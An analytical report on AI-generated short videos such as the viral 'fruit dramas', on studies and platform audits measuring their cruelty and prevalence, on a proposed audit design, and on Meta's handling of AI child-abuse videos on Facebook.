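A series can be cruel even if the victim wins, because few people see the whole of it. The humiliation comes early, in the free episodes and the advertisements, and the golden peel may come after the paywall. Someone who watches all sixty episodes of a revenge drama gets a story about justice, but far more people see the advertisement, which is a minute of a woman being thrown out of her home. The revenge is often humiliating too, with the villain on his knees. Viewers may enjoy that part most, much as the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' survey still wanted tweets that attacked the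 other side.

China regulates these stories fairly closely. Since June 2024 its broadcasting regulator has required microdramas to be reviewed before they go online, although it leaves the lowest-budget productions to the platforms. In April 2026, according to 钛媒体, the internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including what it called "digital swill". In May the drama platform Hongguo blocked or removed more than 20,000 animated dramas for violations of every kind, so it is unclear how many of them were cruel.

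### From health tips to a cheating strawberry

The AI versions began with pets. CGTN describes Chinese serials in which cats and dogs act out palace intrigues and office betrayals. One of the most successful, *The Cat Daddy Chronicles*, has a kind premise, in which a cat raises a human baby. It had more than a million followers.

The talking fruit also have a precursor in educational videos of talking objects. DataEye reports that in late 2025 a custom version of ChatGPT called Object Talk began writing scripts and image prompts for any object a user named. Early results were educational, with characters such as a drop of water explaining hydration or a bad-tempered bottle of hand wash giving skin care advice. The first well-known fruit drama appeared on TikTok on 28 February 2026 with a soundtrack labelled "HealthyTipsForU", so its maker may have previously made videos of this kind.

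Know Your Meme's *Cheating AI Fruit*, a user-written entry in an encyclopedia of internet trends, records the first three parts of the series:

| Part | Posted | Plot | Views in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 February | A strawberry has an affair with her eggplant boss and gives birth to an eggplant | Over 2.9 million |
| 2 | 1 March | Her husband marries an orange and throws out his wife and the baby | Over 24 million |
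| 3 | 2 March | The boss refuses to help; she works to feed the baby and buys a gun | Over 4.9 million |

The audience in this table grew eightfold when the mother and baby were evicted, and a producer might conclude that the eviction caused the jump. Part 3, in which the two of them are poor and desperate, lost most of that audience. With only three videos, luck could explain both the jump and the fall.

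The table shows that many viewers didn't watch the parts as a serial. Part 2 had at least 19 million more views than either of its neighbours, so most of its views came from people who never saw the affair that led to the eviction or what became of the baby. TikTok had put a single episode in their feeds, and what attracted them was whatever happened in that clip, which was mostly the eviction.

Copies appeared within a day. On 1 March another account posted a video about a blueberry who cheats with a banana. A 2 March video, about a blueberry who has a zucchini's baby, drew 1.2 million views in two weeks. The copies kept the affair and the telltale baby but changed the fruit. Copying began before anyone could have known that part 2 would be the hit, so the eviction's success can't explain the first wave. By mid-March the original series had reached its twelfth part.

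### Fruit Love Island

The biggest fruit drama was *Fruit Love Island*, a parody of *Love Island*, the British reality show in which young people pair off in a villa. An anonymous account called Ai Cinema launched it on 13 March 2026. C21Media's *Fruit Love Island takes social media by storm* counts 22 episodes of two to four minutes, with more than 300 million views in total. The account gained three million followers in nine days. The fifteenth episode had 39 million views two weeks after its release, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

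Most of the series was about flirting. A voluptuous green apple hosted it, and in a typical scene a watermelon and a dragon fruit chatted over cocktails at sunset. It had rougher moments, including a punch between two female rivals, and commentators complained that it humiliated its female characters for laughs. In *„Fruit Love Island” i fenomen hate-watchingu*, the Polish critic Kasprzak (2026) contrasts the cute form with a misogynistic plot whose moral is that women are treacherous and so deserve their punishment. Still, suffering doesn't seem to have been the main attraction. The episodes averaged well over ten million views without relying on it, which counts against the idea that fruit dramas need cruelty to succeed.

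Some of the audience came to laugh at the series. Ludmila Lupinacci, a lecturer in digital media at the University of Leeds, told AFP that the visual errors might make the clips funnier and more engaging, "even if prone to mockery and hate-watching". She also thought people wanted help switching off, perhaps because the same platforms show them so much violent and stressful content. A recommender can't easily distinguish mocking viewers from devoted ones, and an opinion piece in Dazed points out that even a disgusted comment on a fruit video helps promote it.

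The series ended within about two weeks of its start, after TikTok had reportedly begun to remove episodes as "low quality content". UMSU's *AI-Generated "Slop" is Going Mainstream—and Platforms Aren't Stopping It*, an article from a Melbourne students' union, says that only 10 of the 22 original episodes stayed up, and that the creator announced the end on 28 March, blaming harassment and lost revenue. IBTimes UK's *Fruit Love Island Creator Threatens Cancellation* reported that a backup YouTube channel was also gone. DataEye says TikTok banned the creator, but this seems inconsistent with the finale, whose caption thanked people for watching. Most likely the removals made the series less worth the effort, since the creator claimed to spend hours on every episode, writing scripts and redoing scenes that the generator had spoiled.

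The imitators were quicker. A worker in the Chinese drama business told 北京晚报 that an experienced person with a live-action script and AI tools could finish a video in under an hour, and more than ten in a day. A creator with over 100,000 followers said earlier microdramas had already tested what goes viral, so fruit makers only had to copy it and change the names. Dragon fruit and kiwis tend to be villains because they look striking, spiky durians and pineapples are the bosses, and soft peaches and strawberries are the heroines. This casting lets viewers tell good characters from bad ones at a glance, which saves time in a one-minute episode.

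Many of the Chinese makers earned money by teaching others. Most of the courses the reporter found cost about 399 yuan, and one seller also charged 168 yuan a month for software that disguised other people's videos as new ones. To show what a student could earn, this seller sent a screenshot of 5,428 yuan in earnings for the week of 2 to 8 March. That was within days of the first strawberry video and before *Fruit Love Island* began, so the money may have come from something other than fruit videos. A university student who paid 899 yuan for an advanced course posted videos for three months and got almost no likes.

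By August the form had spread well beyond fruit and English. *De Virginia Fonseca a Barbie Carioca* (Monteiro, 2026) describes AI soap operas in Brazil that feature invented versions of real influencers alongside the fruit. Elsewhere people made *Fruit Paternity Court* and *Too Fruity to Handle*. Bogdan Nesvit, co-founder of the Ukrainian drama company Holywater, has written that AI-generated series already account for 30% of microdrama views in China. Holywater sells such series and benefits if investors accept this figure, but the hits on TikTok make a large share easy to believe.

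### Blame in 137 fruit dramas

Riccio, who studies generative AI at the University of Amsterdam, tried to count what happens in these plots. *I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry* describes how Riccio came across a fruit drama on Instagram, watched it, and then received more and more of them. From mid-March to late April 2026, Riccio saved every AI minidrama that appeared in this feed, collecting 137 videos from 61 accounts. The videos either had no speech or were in one of seven languages.

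Riccio recorded whether each video portrayed a main female or male character negatively, and why, and whether it included a pregnancy, especially one from an affair. A main female character was portrayed negatively in 73.7% of cases and a main male character in 33.6%, which would be 101 and 46 of the 137 videos. The typical husband was loyal and hard-working, while the typical wife was unfaithful, greedy or jealous. Riccio observes that this gives the wife more to do, since her misdeeds drive the plot while the husband stays innocent because he is passive.

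Riccio sorted the women's faults into 22 categories. Some are serious wrongs, such as child abuse, sexual violence and abandoning a baby. Other videos target a female character who has done nothing wrong, mocking her for her body shape or for menstruating, or shaming her because her account on "OnlyFruits", a parody of the subscription site OnlyFans, embarrasses the men of her family. In a category that Riccio considers especially harmful, a woman assaults a man and then convinces everyone that she is the victim.

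Pregnancy appeared in 31.4% of the videos, and in 65.1% of those the baby's looks gave away the mother's affair. That is about 28 videos, or a fifth of the collection, with some version of the eggplant baby. Riccio argues that this joke depends on the logic of racism, since everyone can see from the baby's colour that it doesn't belong. The parallel is obvious in one video about a brown strawberry who has painted himself red all his life. His wife gives birth to one red twin and one brown one, and both parents mistreat the brown child.

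The gap between 73.7% and 33.6% is far too wide to be chance in a sample of this size. Bias is a more serious concern. Riccio's interest began with a story about a cheating wife, and Instagram may have responded by recommending more stories like it rather than a representative selection of fruit dramas. Riccio acknowledges this and adds that viewers generally find these videos through a feed that adapts in the same way. The 137 videos came from 61 accounts, so some were probably episodes of the same serial, and one wicked character could be counted several times. Several videos and accounts also disappeared before Riccio could finish annotating them.

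One person made all the judgments, so there is no measure of agreement like the one Papadamou and colleagues reported for the Elsagate videos. There is also no comparison group of live-action microdramas or television soaps judged on the same three questions, so we can't tell whether women fare worse in the fruit dramas than in the stories they copy.

The study also measures blame rather than cruelty. An unfaithful wife counts as a negative character whether her husband forgives her or leaves her and the baby on the street. Riccio doesn't report how many videos fall into each of the 22 categories. The 73.7% is therefore good evidence that one person's feed was full of videos portraying wives negatively, but it doesn't show how many of the videos relied on suffering.

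This figure is compatible with the Beijing reporter's finding that most Chinese fruit dramas were revenge stories, often with a wronged heroine who triumphs. The same video could count toward both. *Banana Woman's Revenge* has a virtuous banana, a faithless coconut and a grape who takes another woman's boyfriend. If the video treats the grape harshly enough, Riccio might have recorded a negative female character in a story that the reporter would classify as a woman's comeback.

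### Cuteness as a way past moderation

Riccio mainly argues that a cute style helps such plots spread on platforms with rules against violent and sexual material. The videos depict assault, forced pregnancy and child abuse, but their characters are round, soft and brightly coloured. Riccio calls this "aesthetic laundering". A live-action scene of the same events would have to treat them seriously and take longer, whereas these videos show them in seconds and make them seem trivial. Once the style gets a video past the filter, cliffhangers keep people watching, and the recommender responds by showing it to more people. Makers need not plan any of this, because generators readily produce cute characters from what they learned in training.

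The argument involves two effects that need separate evidence. One is that moderators and classifiers may fail to recognize an assault when the victim is a fruit. The best evidence for this comes from a Chinese maker with several dozen students, who told 北京晚报 that platforms readily took down AI dramas with human characters and that the fruit versions fared somewhat better. Captions still had to avoid words such as "affair", "mistress" and "revenge". The maker has practical experience of which videos stay up, but also sells a course. If the claim is accurate, fruit dramas succeeded in China partly because moderation removed competing dramas with human characters.

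Riccio didn't compare removal rates, and the disappearances in the sample could have had many causes. TikTok did remove episodes of *Fruit Love Island*, reportedly for low quality, so a cute style doesn't guarantee that a video stays up. A platform may also knowingly allow in a cartoon what it would delete in realistic footage. In that case the filter is working as intended, and the dispute is about the rule. Only the platforms can easily run a fair test, which would render the same scripts once with fruit and once with human characters and submit both versions to a platform's moderation system without publishing them.

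The other effect is on the audience. In Open Forum's *The rotten fruit of AI slop*, two academics at Australian Catholic University apply moral disengagement, the psychological idea that people relax their judgment when harm seems abstract or indirect. A viewer who would turn off a realistic assault may keep watching when the attacker is a banana. The academics also suggest that the videos are strange enough to make people curious but rarely disturbing enough to make them leave. They offer no data on fruit dramas, but the suggestion fits the model by Immorlica and colleagues, in which creators can use more unpleasant tricks when users tolerate more. Cuteness, which a generator can add at no extra cost, would raise that tolerance.

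Cuteness also attracts children. An account that describes its videos as early-learning animation posted a drama, with nearly 90,000 likes, that opens with a watermelon swinging a large knife at a baby in a cradle because the baby is a passion fruit. On other fruit dramas, the Beijing reporter saw viewers wishing in the comments for good marks in their school exams. Brazil's government gave similar reasons when it raised YouTube's recommended minimum age from 14 to 16. According to Agenda do Poder's *Government raises YouTube rating after warning about sensitive content; understand what changes*, an official note described "fruit soap operas" whose characters appeal to children and whose stories include domestic violence, rape and murder. Fruit dramas disguise violence with cute characters, as the Elsagate videos did, but most of their makers seem to want viewers of any age.

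### The gore variants and the claim of escalation

In August 2026 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes research on how extremists use the internet, released *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), a report on a much more violent kind of fruit video. It describes TikTok clips in which cartoon fruit and vegetables do little except torture and dismember one another. Some imitate drug cartels' videos of killings. Others borrow the look of jihadist propaganda or the symbols of neo-Nazi groups, and some of the comments beneath them refer to the number of victims in real shootings. Pugnana treats the clips as imitations of a style and doesn't think committed members of these movements made them.

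The report describes a progression from absurd drama to explicit gore, in which the search for engagement pushes viewers toward ever more extreme material. DataEye describes a similar progression across the genre, from hand wash to adulterous fruit to pregnant seahorses and cockroaches, each more novel than the last. Observers pick examples that stand out, and the escalation is less consistent than these examples suggest when put in date order. The most popular series of March, for instance, was a dating show that was gentler than the strawberry's eviction two weeks before.

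Pugnana found the gore through "online monitoring" but gives no sample size, count or earlier measurement. More gory videos could turn up without any change in their share. If makers posted 10,000 fruit videos in one month and 100,000 in a later one, and 1% were gory in both, the number of gory videos would rise from 100 to 1,000. To show a drift, researchers would need comparable samples of fruit videos from, say, March and August, saved soon after posting because TikTok bans this material.

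Even a rising share of gory videos would not show who was responsible. The selection loop predicts that makers of fruit melodramas moved toward gore because their harsher episodes did better. Alternatively, people who already liked violent material may have taken up a popular meme. Pugnana reports that such users had earlier made AI videos celebrating terrorist attacks in the style of whatever was going viral, which favours the second explanation. That explanation also resembles Bridle's account of Elsagate, in which the cruelty came from outside the children's genre. Upload histories could decide between the two by showing whether the gory accounts began with love stories. Testing the claim about viewers would require tracking what people watch after their first fruit drama.

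### Soap operas and fairy tales

Defenders of fruit dramas can reply that none of this is new. Soap operas have long used secret affairs and doubtful paternity. Hansel and Gretel's parents leave them in the forest to starve. Riccio compares the wicked strawberry to the femme fatale, the dangerous seductress of older films.

The reply is clearly right about the plots. The makers of the fruit dramas say they copy live-action templates, and the unfaithful wife was a stock character long before AI. But this means Riccio's figure needs a baseline. If a sample of television soaps showed a bad woman in seven episodes out of ten, the figure would reflect melodrama in general rather than anything specific to fruit dramas.

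Folk tales also went through a slow selection for attention, because storytellers repeated what held their listeners, and plenty of cruelty survived. The long history of cruel stories is therefore poor evidence that such selection is harmless. Selection is now faster, and the feedback is different. A storyteller can see that a child is frightened and stop or soften the story. The Brothers Grimm revised their tales over several editions, and turned Hansel and Gretel's cruel mother into a stepmother. Someone who posts ten AI fruit dramas a day learns only how many people watched.

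Length also matters. The children in the fairy tale get home, and the betrayed wife in a soap opera has years of episodes to recover. Viewers of the fruit versions often don't see the rest of the story. Most views of the strawberry's eviction came from people who didn't see the part before or the part after. Riccio followed a similar serial until its heroine was in jail and a mysterious lemon had offered to get her out, and then the account disappeared from the feed.

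Adults also used to have a better idea of what children were watching. A parent usually picks the fairy tale, and a soap opera with human actors looks like a programme for adults. A mother in Beijing told 北京晚报 that her child had spent much of a month watching fruit cartoons on a tablet. She was not worried until the child kept using the words for "affair" and "mistress".

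## What audits of AI-generated video have counted, 2025 to 2026

Reporters and critics write about the fruit dramas they happen to notice, so their examples can't show how common cruel AI videos are. Since 2025 several groups have tried to count AI video more systematically, often by opening an account and recording what the platform showed. Most counted how much of the feed was made with AI, but very few recorded whether anybody in the videos suffered.

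### New accounts on YouTube and TikTok

The most widely quoted counts come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools. For its *AI Slop Report*, staff opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts. They judged 104 of them (21%) to be AI slop and 165 (33%) to be "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical video that is often made with AI. The two groups can overlap, so the percentages can't be added. The page has no publication date, but Kapwing states there that the data were correct as of October 2025. PPC Land's date for the report, 28 November 2024, is therefore impossible and probably a slip for 2025.

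In May 2026 Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop, although one of the page's headings reads "one in three".

The two results, 21% and 59%, come from different platforms as well as different dates, so they don't establish a rise. The definition of slop is also loose. On TikTok, Kapwing counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, plus cheaply made compilations with AI scripts and voices. That definition includes a carefully made AI history lesson but excludes a careless clip that passes for real footage.

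Each result also depends on a single account. If the 500 videos were independent draws, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. They clearly weren't, because the account's first 16 YouTube Shorts included no slop or brainrot. When a third of videos are brainrot, chance alone would produce such a start about once in 600 attempts. The feed probably changed as the account scrolled, and a second account might have seen a very different mix. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), fewer than 10% of the videos in passive scrolling were harmful overall, but the figures for two of the youth accounts were about 14% and 25%.

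Kapwing also checked 10,742 featured videos on TikTok's pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. Under children's tags, 1,147 of 2,000 videos (57.4%) were AI slop, compared with 1.3% for fashion. Among those children's tags, the share ranged from about a tenth for #babytok to 97 of 100 for #cartoonkids. The 57.4% covers only videos that TikTok featured under the tags Kapwing chose, though Kapwing presents it as the share of all TikTok videos aimed at children.

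Kapwing did not count cruel videos, but judging by its descriptions, the most successful AI channels on YouTube don't seem to have relied on cruelty. An Indian channel with 2.07 billion views showed a monkey in comic and touching human situations. A South Korean channel had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, which typically showed cute pets defeating wild animals. These videos are somewhat violent, but their appeal seems to be the underdog's victory. However, Kapwing found these channels on lists of trending channels, where a cruel channel that YouTube had demoted would be unlikely to appear.

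Kapwing had no sample of uploads, and it says it can't tell whether YouTube's recommender favours AI slop or people simply upload a lot of it.

### What automated accounts post

In June 2025 Stanusch and colleagues at AI Forensics, the non-profit where Martin Degeling works, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and over 80% of those came from accounts that specialize in automated production. The researchers found only 13 AI posts on Instagram.

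AI Forensics then studied 354 such accounts directly in *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, published in December 2025. To find them, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) steered a new TikTok account's recommendations toward AI video. They opened a few dozen AI posts, then scrolled for two hours on each of three days, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. From 13 August to 13 September they visited every account daily. The accounts had posted 43,798 items, with 4.5 billion views. The report's summary dates all of these items to the monitoring period, but its detailed results date only 9,898 to it.

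Almost a third of the accounts posted sexualized images of women, some of whom looked underage. Others faked news reports or spread stereotypes about immigrants and Jews. Twenty-two accounts came closest to cruelty. They specialized in scenes of young women in crowded metro carriages, and some scenes appeared to show men assaulting them. Another 18 accounts mixed AI and ordinary footage, often to tell "shocking" stories about subjects such as human misery. The researchers had no category for suffering or humiliation, so their data don't show what share was cruel. They acknowledge that they may have found so many sexualized accounts because TikTok kept offering them more of whatever they had just watched.

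The number of videos an account uploaded correlated only weakly with its views (0.20), and no account was in the top ten for both. Five of the ten accounts with the most uploads posted sexualized women or girls. None of the ten most-viewed accounts did, and they mainly posted toddlers, animals, cartoons and clickbait stories.

If makers copied whatever got views, the prolific accounts should have switched to toddlers and animals. Their makers may have been slow to learn, or TikTok may have limited the reach of sexualized posts. The accounts may also have had other ways to make money, since some sold products or courses. One month of monitoring is too short to tell, but the mismatch is a reason not to assume that the selection loop works quickly.

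Makers were also less likely to be paid directly than their tutorials suggest. TikTok's rewards programme requires a minimum number of followers, which 129 accounts had, but only 13% of their posts met the other conditions for payment. An eight-second clip from Google's Veo 3 cost $3.20, while one of the cheaper generators charged 40 cents for five seconds. A maker who posts several clips a day at the higher price without earning anything will soon run out of money or change subject, while one who uses a free generator can carry on indefinitely.

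The report also found that 55% of about 25,000 posts from the accounts had no AI label, although TikTok requires people to label realistic AI content. The makers had disclosed AI in 42% of the posts, and TikTok had added its own generic label to 1.38%. Only a tenth of the makers labelled everything. A study that finds AI videos by their labels will therefore miss many of them.

In *Improving Detection and Understanding the Effects of AI-Generated Videos*, Ruffin, Patel and colleagues found the same problem in a narrower collection of 3,293 TikTok videos about American politics from December 2024 and January 2025. They judged 485 to be AI-generated, and none of these had TikTok's AI label. They placed no videos in their category for misleading AI videos that showed a public figure being degraded or harassed, or engaging in crime. But they placed 312 in a general category for false depictions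 of public figures, and some of those may have been humiliating.

### AI videos for children

*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of problems in AI videos for children. It describes a benchmark, a set of examples for testing software, released in July 2026. Four researchers collected videos by hand from TikTok, YouTube and RedNote, a Chinese platform, taking only those marked as AI-generated that also had a child-related tag such as "early education". Experts then labelled 605 videos for 26 possible risks to preschool children. Three annotators worked independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

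The most common problems were distorted bodies and content that could give children wrong ideas about the body. Dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety warnings, confused logic, horror and upsetting emotion were also frequent. Horror and upsetting emotion come closest to cruelty, but those categories could include a harmless ghost or a lost teddy bear.

Mi and colleagues collected the 605 videos to test a video-reviewing program, so the videos are not a representative sample. They included no human-made cartoons for comparison and did not report how often the annotators agreed before their discussions. Their arithmetic also contains a small error, because removing the 25 listed exclusions from the original 650 videos leaves 625, not 605.

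A later repeat of this count could be misleading if it combined all the risks into one figure. Better generators will produce fewer extra limbs, so the total share of "risky" videos could fall even while the share with frightening plots rises.

Reporters for *The New York Times* also found more nonsense than cruelty when they reviewed over 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children, in an article The Star reprinted as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). They watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one 15-minute session, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI visuals. In a typical example, a horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg. A paediatrician told them that the main problem was how meaningless the videos were. One mother had found disturbing Shorts in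 her two-year-old's history, but the article doesn't describe them.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the *Times* had found such videos throughout YouTube Kids. The *Times* article says its reporters focused on Shorts and mentions three YouTube Kids videos, which YouTube removed.

### Short videos recommended to children in 2023

A larger study has more relevant categories but offers little evidence about AI. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had recommended to 396 invented users aged 8 or 16. It doesn't separate AI from human work, and its data come from April and May 2023, before convincing video generators were available, so people presumably made nearly all of the videos.

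Coders judged whether each video was aimed at children, whether it was "problematic" because of things like violence or nudity, and whether it was mentally distressing. Of the 719 videos aimed at children, 259 (36%) were problematic, distressing or both. That share is probably too high, because one coder's judgment was enough to put a video in a category. By that rule, about one video in six was aimed at children, although the average rating for this was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "distressing" category also included luxury lifestyles and makeup videos that might make a teenager feel inadequate.

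Even so, researchers could use the collection as a baseline from before the AI boom by recoding it for cruelty and applying the same definition to a new sample gathered with similar profiles. The original percentages can't be the baseline because they cover too many things besides suffering.

### Do harmful videos get more attention?

Xue and colleagues also found that distressing videos had fewer views and likes than others, while problematic ones didn't differ significantly in views, likes or comments. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports a similar result from China, based on 500 potentially harmful videos of teenagers and 500 harmless ones from each of two platforms. The potentially harmful videos got half as many likes on average as the harmless ones on Douyin, and 89% as many on Kwai.

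These results count against the idea that harmful videos are generally more popular, but they have important limits. People may watch videos they would be embarrassed to like. Moderation may also have lowered the numbers, as it did for YouTube's borderline videos. And Xue and colleagues studied only videos that the platforms had recommended to the invented users.

There is some evidence in the other direction. CyberWell, which logs antisemitic content, found that posts glorifying or calling for violence spread fastest, according to PPC Land. But CyberWell was comparing hateful posts with one another, so its finding doesn't show that a violent post spreads faster than a harmless one.

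### Audits of harm and change over time

No audit appears to have measured the share of cruel videos among AI clips on two dates, or compared it with the share among human-made videos selected the same way. Audits of other content have used most of the methods such a study would need.

For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) collected 36,971 videos with accounts posing as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. An AI model classified a tenth of the videos, using eight still frames and text from each. When the accounts only scrolled, the harmful share was highest in Italy, where it reached 48.6% for the 19-year-old persona. When they searched for harmful keywords, 35% to 56% of the videos returned were harmful, but the effect of searching was temporary.

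*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* found a rate of under 10%, about a fifth of the Italian figure, using an AI model that read only the videos' descriptions. TikTok may have become worse between the two studies, but either the difference in method or the choice of country could easily explain the gap. The model that Saffari and Pierri used also agreed only moderately with native speakers, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.57 for the annotators in the Elsagate study by Papadamou and colleagues.

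Other audits track what an account is recommended over time. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), researchers ran TikTok accounts with fixed patterns of behaviour for a week. Potentially harmful mental-health videos increased most for accounts whose first activity suggested distress. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) applies a similar method to divisive subjects. These studies measure how a recommender adapts to one viewer, which could happen even if the platform's mix of videos never changed.

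In the largest study of this kind, *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) classified 685,842 videos and found that recommendations moved away from sensitive political subjects toward entertainment and favored joyful or neutral content. This is evidence against a general pull toward distressing content. But two of the three starting points were political disputes in Asia, and the analysis relied on the videos' text, so a cruel clip with a cheerful caption might have counted as joyful.

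The best model for measuring drift is an audit of misinformation. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* compares two rounds of data, weighted by how many people saw each post. Misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. The second round was in October 2025, according to the Social Science Research Council. Two rounds can show a difference, but a busy month for false news could produce the same result as a steady rise.

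### A study that could detect drift toward cruelty

A decisive audit would repeat its procedure every month for at least a year. Fads like the fruit dramas can spread within weeks, and twelve measurements would show whether a rise lasted. Each month, the researchers would open new accounts in the same countries, with the same scripted behaviour, because an old account's viewing history could change its feed even if the platform stayed the same. To measure that effect, they could keep a separate group of accounts running all year, some scripted to linger on cruel videos and others to skip them.

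They would also have to save each video as soon as it appeared. By mid-November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts that AI Forensics had initially identified were no longer accessible.

The researchers would then score every video on a scale such as this one:

| Score | Role of suffering, abuse or humiliation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A kitten learns to swim |
| 1 | Incidental | A clumsy father falls into a pool |
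| 2 | Important, but the story offers something else | A betrayed wife returns for revenge |
| 3 | The main attraction | A clip that consists only of a parent tormenting a child |

At least two people should score each video without knowing its date or view count, and the report should include how often they agree. Researchers should also shuffle videos from different months, because scorers who watch cruelty for a year may get used to it and give later videos lower scores. They would separately code each video as AI-generated, human-made or uncertain.

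The samples have to be large because cruel videos may be rare. If the share with a score of 3 rises from 1% to 2%, a sample of 500 would contain about five such videos at first and ten later, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent videos on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Videos in the same feed tend to resemble each other, so researchers would need more than that and should spread the sample over many accounts.

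Software could do a first round of sorting cheaply. Saffari and Pierri spent about $50 on roughly 3,700 videos, or a little over a cent each. Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. If the true share of cruel videos is $p$, the software recognizes a fraction $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of all other videos, then

$$\text{measured share}=sp+f(1-p).$$

Suppose the software recognizes 80% of cruel videos and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the true share of cruel videos doubled from 1% to 2%, the measured share would rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, an increase of less than a third. People would therefore need to check the flagged videos and a large random sample of the unflagged ones every month, because the error rates may change as the videos do.

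The audit should also sample uploads. Suppose that at the start 0.5% of uploads and 1% of recommended videos are cruel, so recommendations contain twice the share found in uploads. A year later, the two figures together would help to locate the cause of any change:

| Cruel share of uploads | Cruel share of recommendations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Makers upload more cruelty, and the recommender treats it as before |
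| 0.5% | 2% | The recommender or the audience has changed |
| 1% | 1% | Makers upload more cruelty, but the platform now limits its reach |

A platform could easily draw a random sample of its uploads. Outsiders can't, but they could choose several hundred makers in advance and record everything they post, much as AI Forensics did. They would have to find those makers without training a feed on a particular kind of video.

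The same records would show whether makers whose cruel videos succeeded went on to make more of them than those whose cruel videos failed. Views depend so much on luck that nearly identical videos would succeed for some makers and fail for others. Comparing what those makers did next would give strong evidence of whether high view counts led them to make more cruel videos.

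## AI videos of child abuse on Facebook, and how platforms responded, 2025 to 2026

In September 2026 the technology site Futurism reported that many Facebook accounts were devoted to AI-generated videos of adults beating and tormenting children. These videos fit the definition of cruelty better than most fruit dramas do, because they contain little besides the abuse. No audit has measured what share of Facebook's videos they make up. The evidence comes from reporters and from Meta's responses to complaints from reporters and users.

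### Futurism's two investigations

*Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) describes "a huge number" of accounts that posted streams of such videos. The children are invented, and many are babies or toddlers. In at least one clip, a child asks to be hit in place of another. That plot appeals to pity, as the pictures of injured children with birthday signs did in 2024. A large audience for it therefore wouldn't show that people enjoy watching children suffer.

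Christian writes that some of the AI material on Facebook has "now grown so dark that it defies easy comprehension". This is a claim that the material has become darker, but the investigation shows only that such videos were on the platform. Futurism had already found very dark AI videos on Facebook at the start of the year, when Tangermann's *Slop Wasteland* blamed easily available video generators for making the platform worse. Neither article compares the share of such videos at two different times.

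Meta handled the accounts erratically. Christian sent the company one account that had posted an especially disturbing set of videos, and Meta eventually took it down. After the article came out, the account was back with all its videos. A spokesperson said Meta was looking into it, and the account then disappeared again. Meta did not answer questions about why it had returned. A follow-up, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (2026), reports that Christian sent Meta 19 more accounts. More than 24 hours later, all 19 were still up and Meta had not replied.

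One day of silence is weaker evidence of "refusing" than that headline implies, since a careful review of 19 accounts could take longer. The reinstatement is harder to excuse because Meta had already seen those videos and decided against them. Either someone reversed that decision or an automated process undid it without anyone noticing.

The other investigation concerns sexual abuse. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, found many Facebook accounts devoted to AI videos of older male coaches touching young female athletes, some of whom look like teenagers. Meta told users who reported them that the videos did not violate its standards, but reversed its decision after Futurism followed up. The athletes in these clips often smile, so a reviewer or classifier that looks for crying and injuries would find neither.

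Other platforms have also acted after journalists raised a problem. *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reports that in September 2026 YouTube took action against a group of accounts that the news site Semafor had named days earlier. YouTube had also removed the channel that showed women being shot after 404 Media asked about it. These cases may be unrepresentative, because platforms also remove a great deal that no journalist sees. But they suggest that platforms respond much less to an ordinary user's report than to an email from the press.

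Late removal also does little to stop makers from copying videos that get views. If they copy successful videos about once a week, an account that stays up for a month gives them about four chances to see its view counts and imitate it. Deleting the account cuts off its audience, but by then other people are already posting videos that use its formula.

### How the videos can fall between rules

A rule against footage of child abuse mainly protects the child in the footage. Each new viewer adds to that child's humiliation, and a report may help the police find the child. Neither reason applies when the child doesn't exist, so a moderator may treat a generated beating as fiction, in which platforms allow a lot of violence.

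Meta reasoned similarly about a sexualized AI video of an adult woman, which it left online because it had no sign that she was real, according to Moon (2026) in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*. According to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, two users reported the video and one appealed, but Meta did not review the post. The user who appealed then told the Board that the video impersonated a friend. Meta's specialists looked at the video only after the Board raised the case, and they merely restricted it to adults. The Board found that it broke Meta's existing rule against intimate imagery shared without consent.

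The user who reported the video knew something that no one could have learned by watching it. Invented children have no friends who could come forward, so a rule that depends on identifying a real victim will never apply to them.

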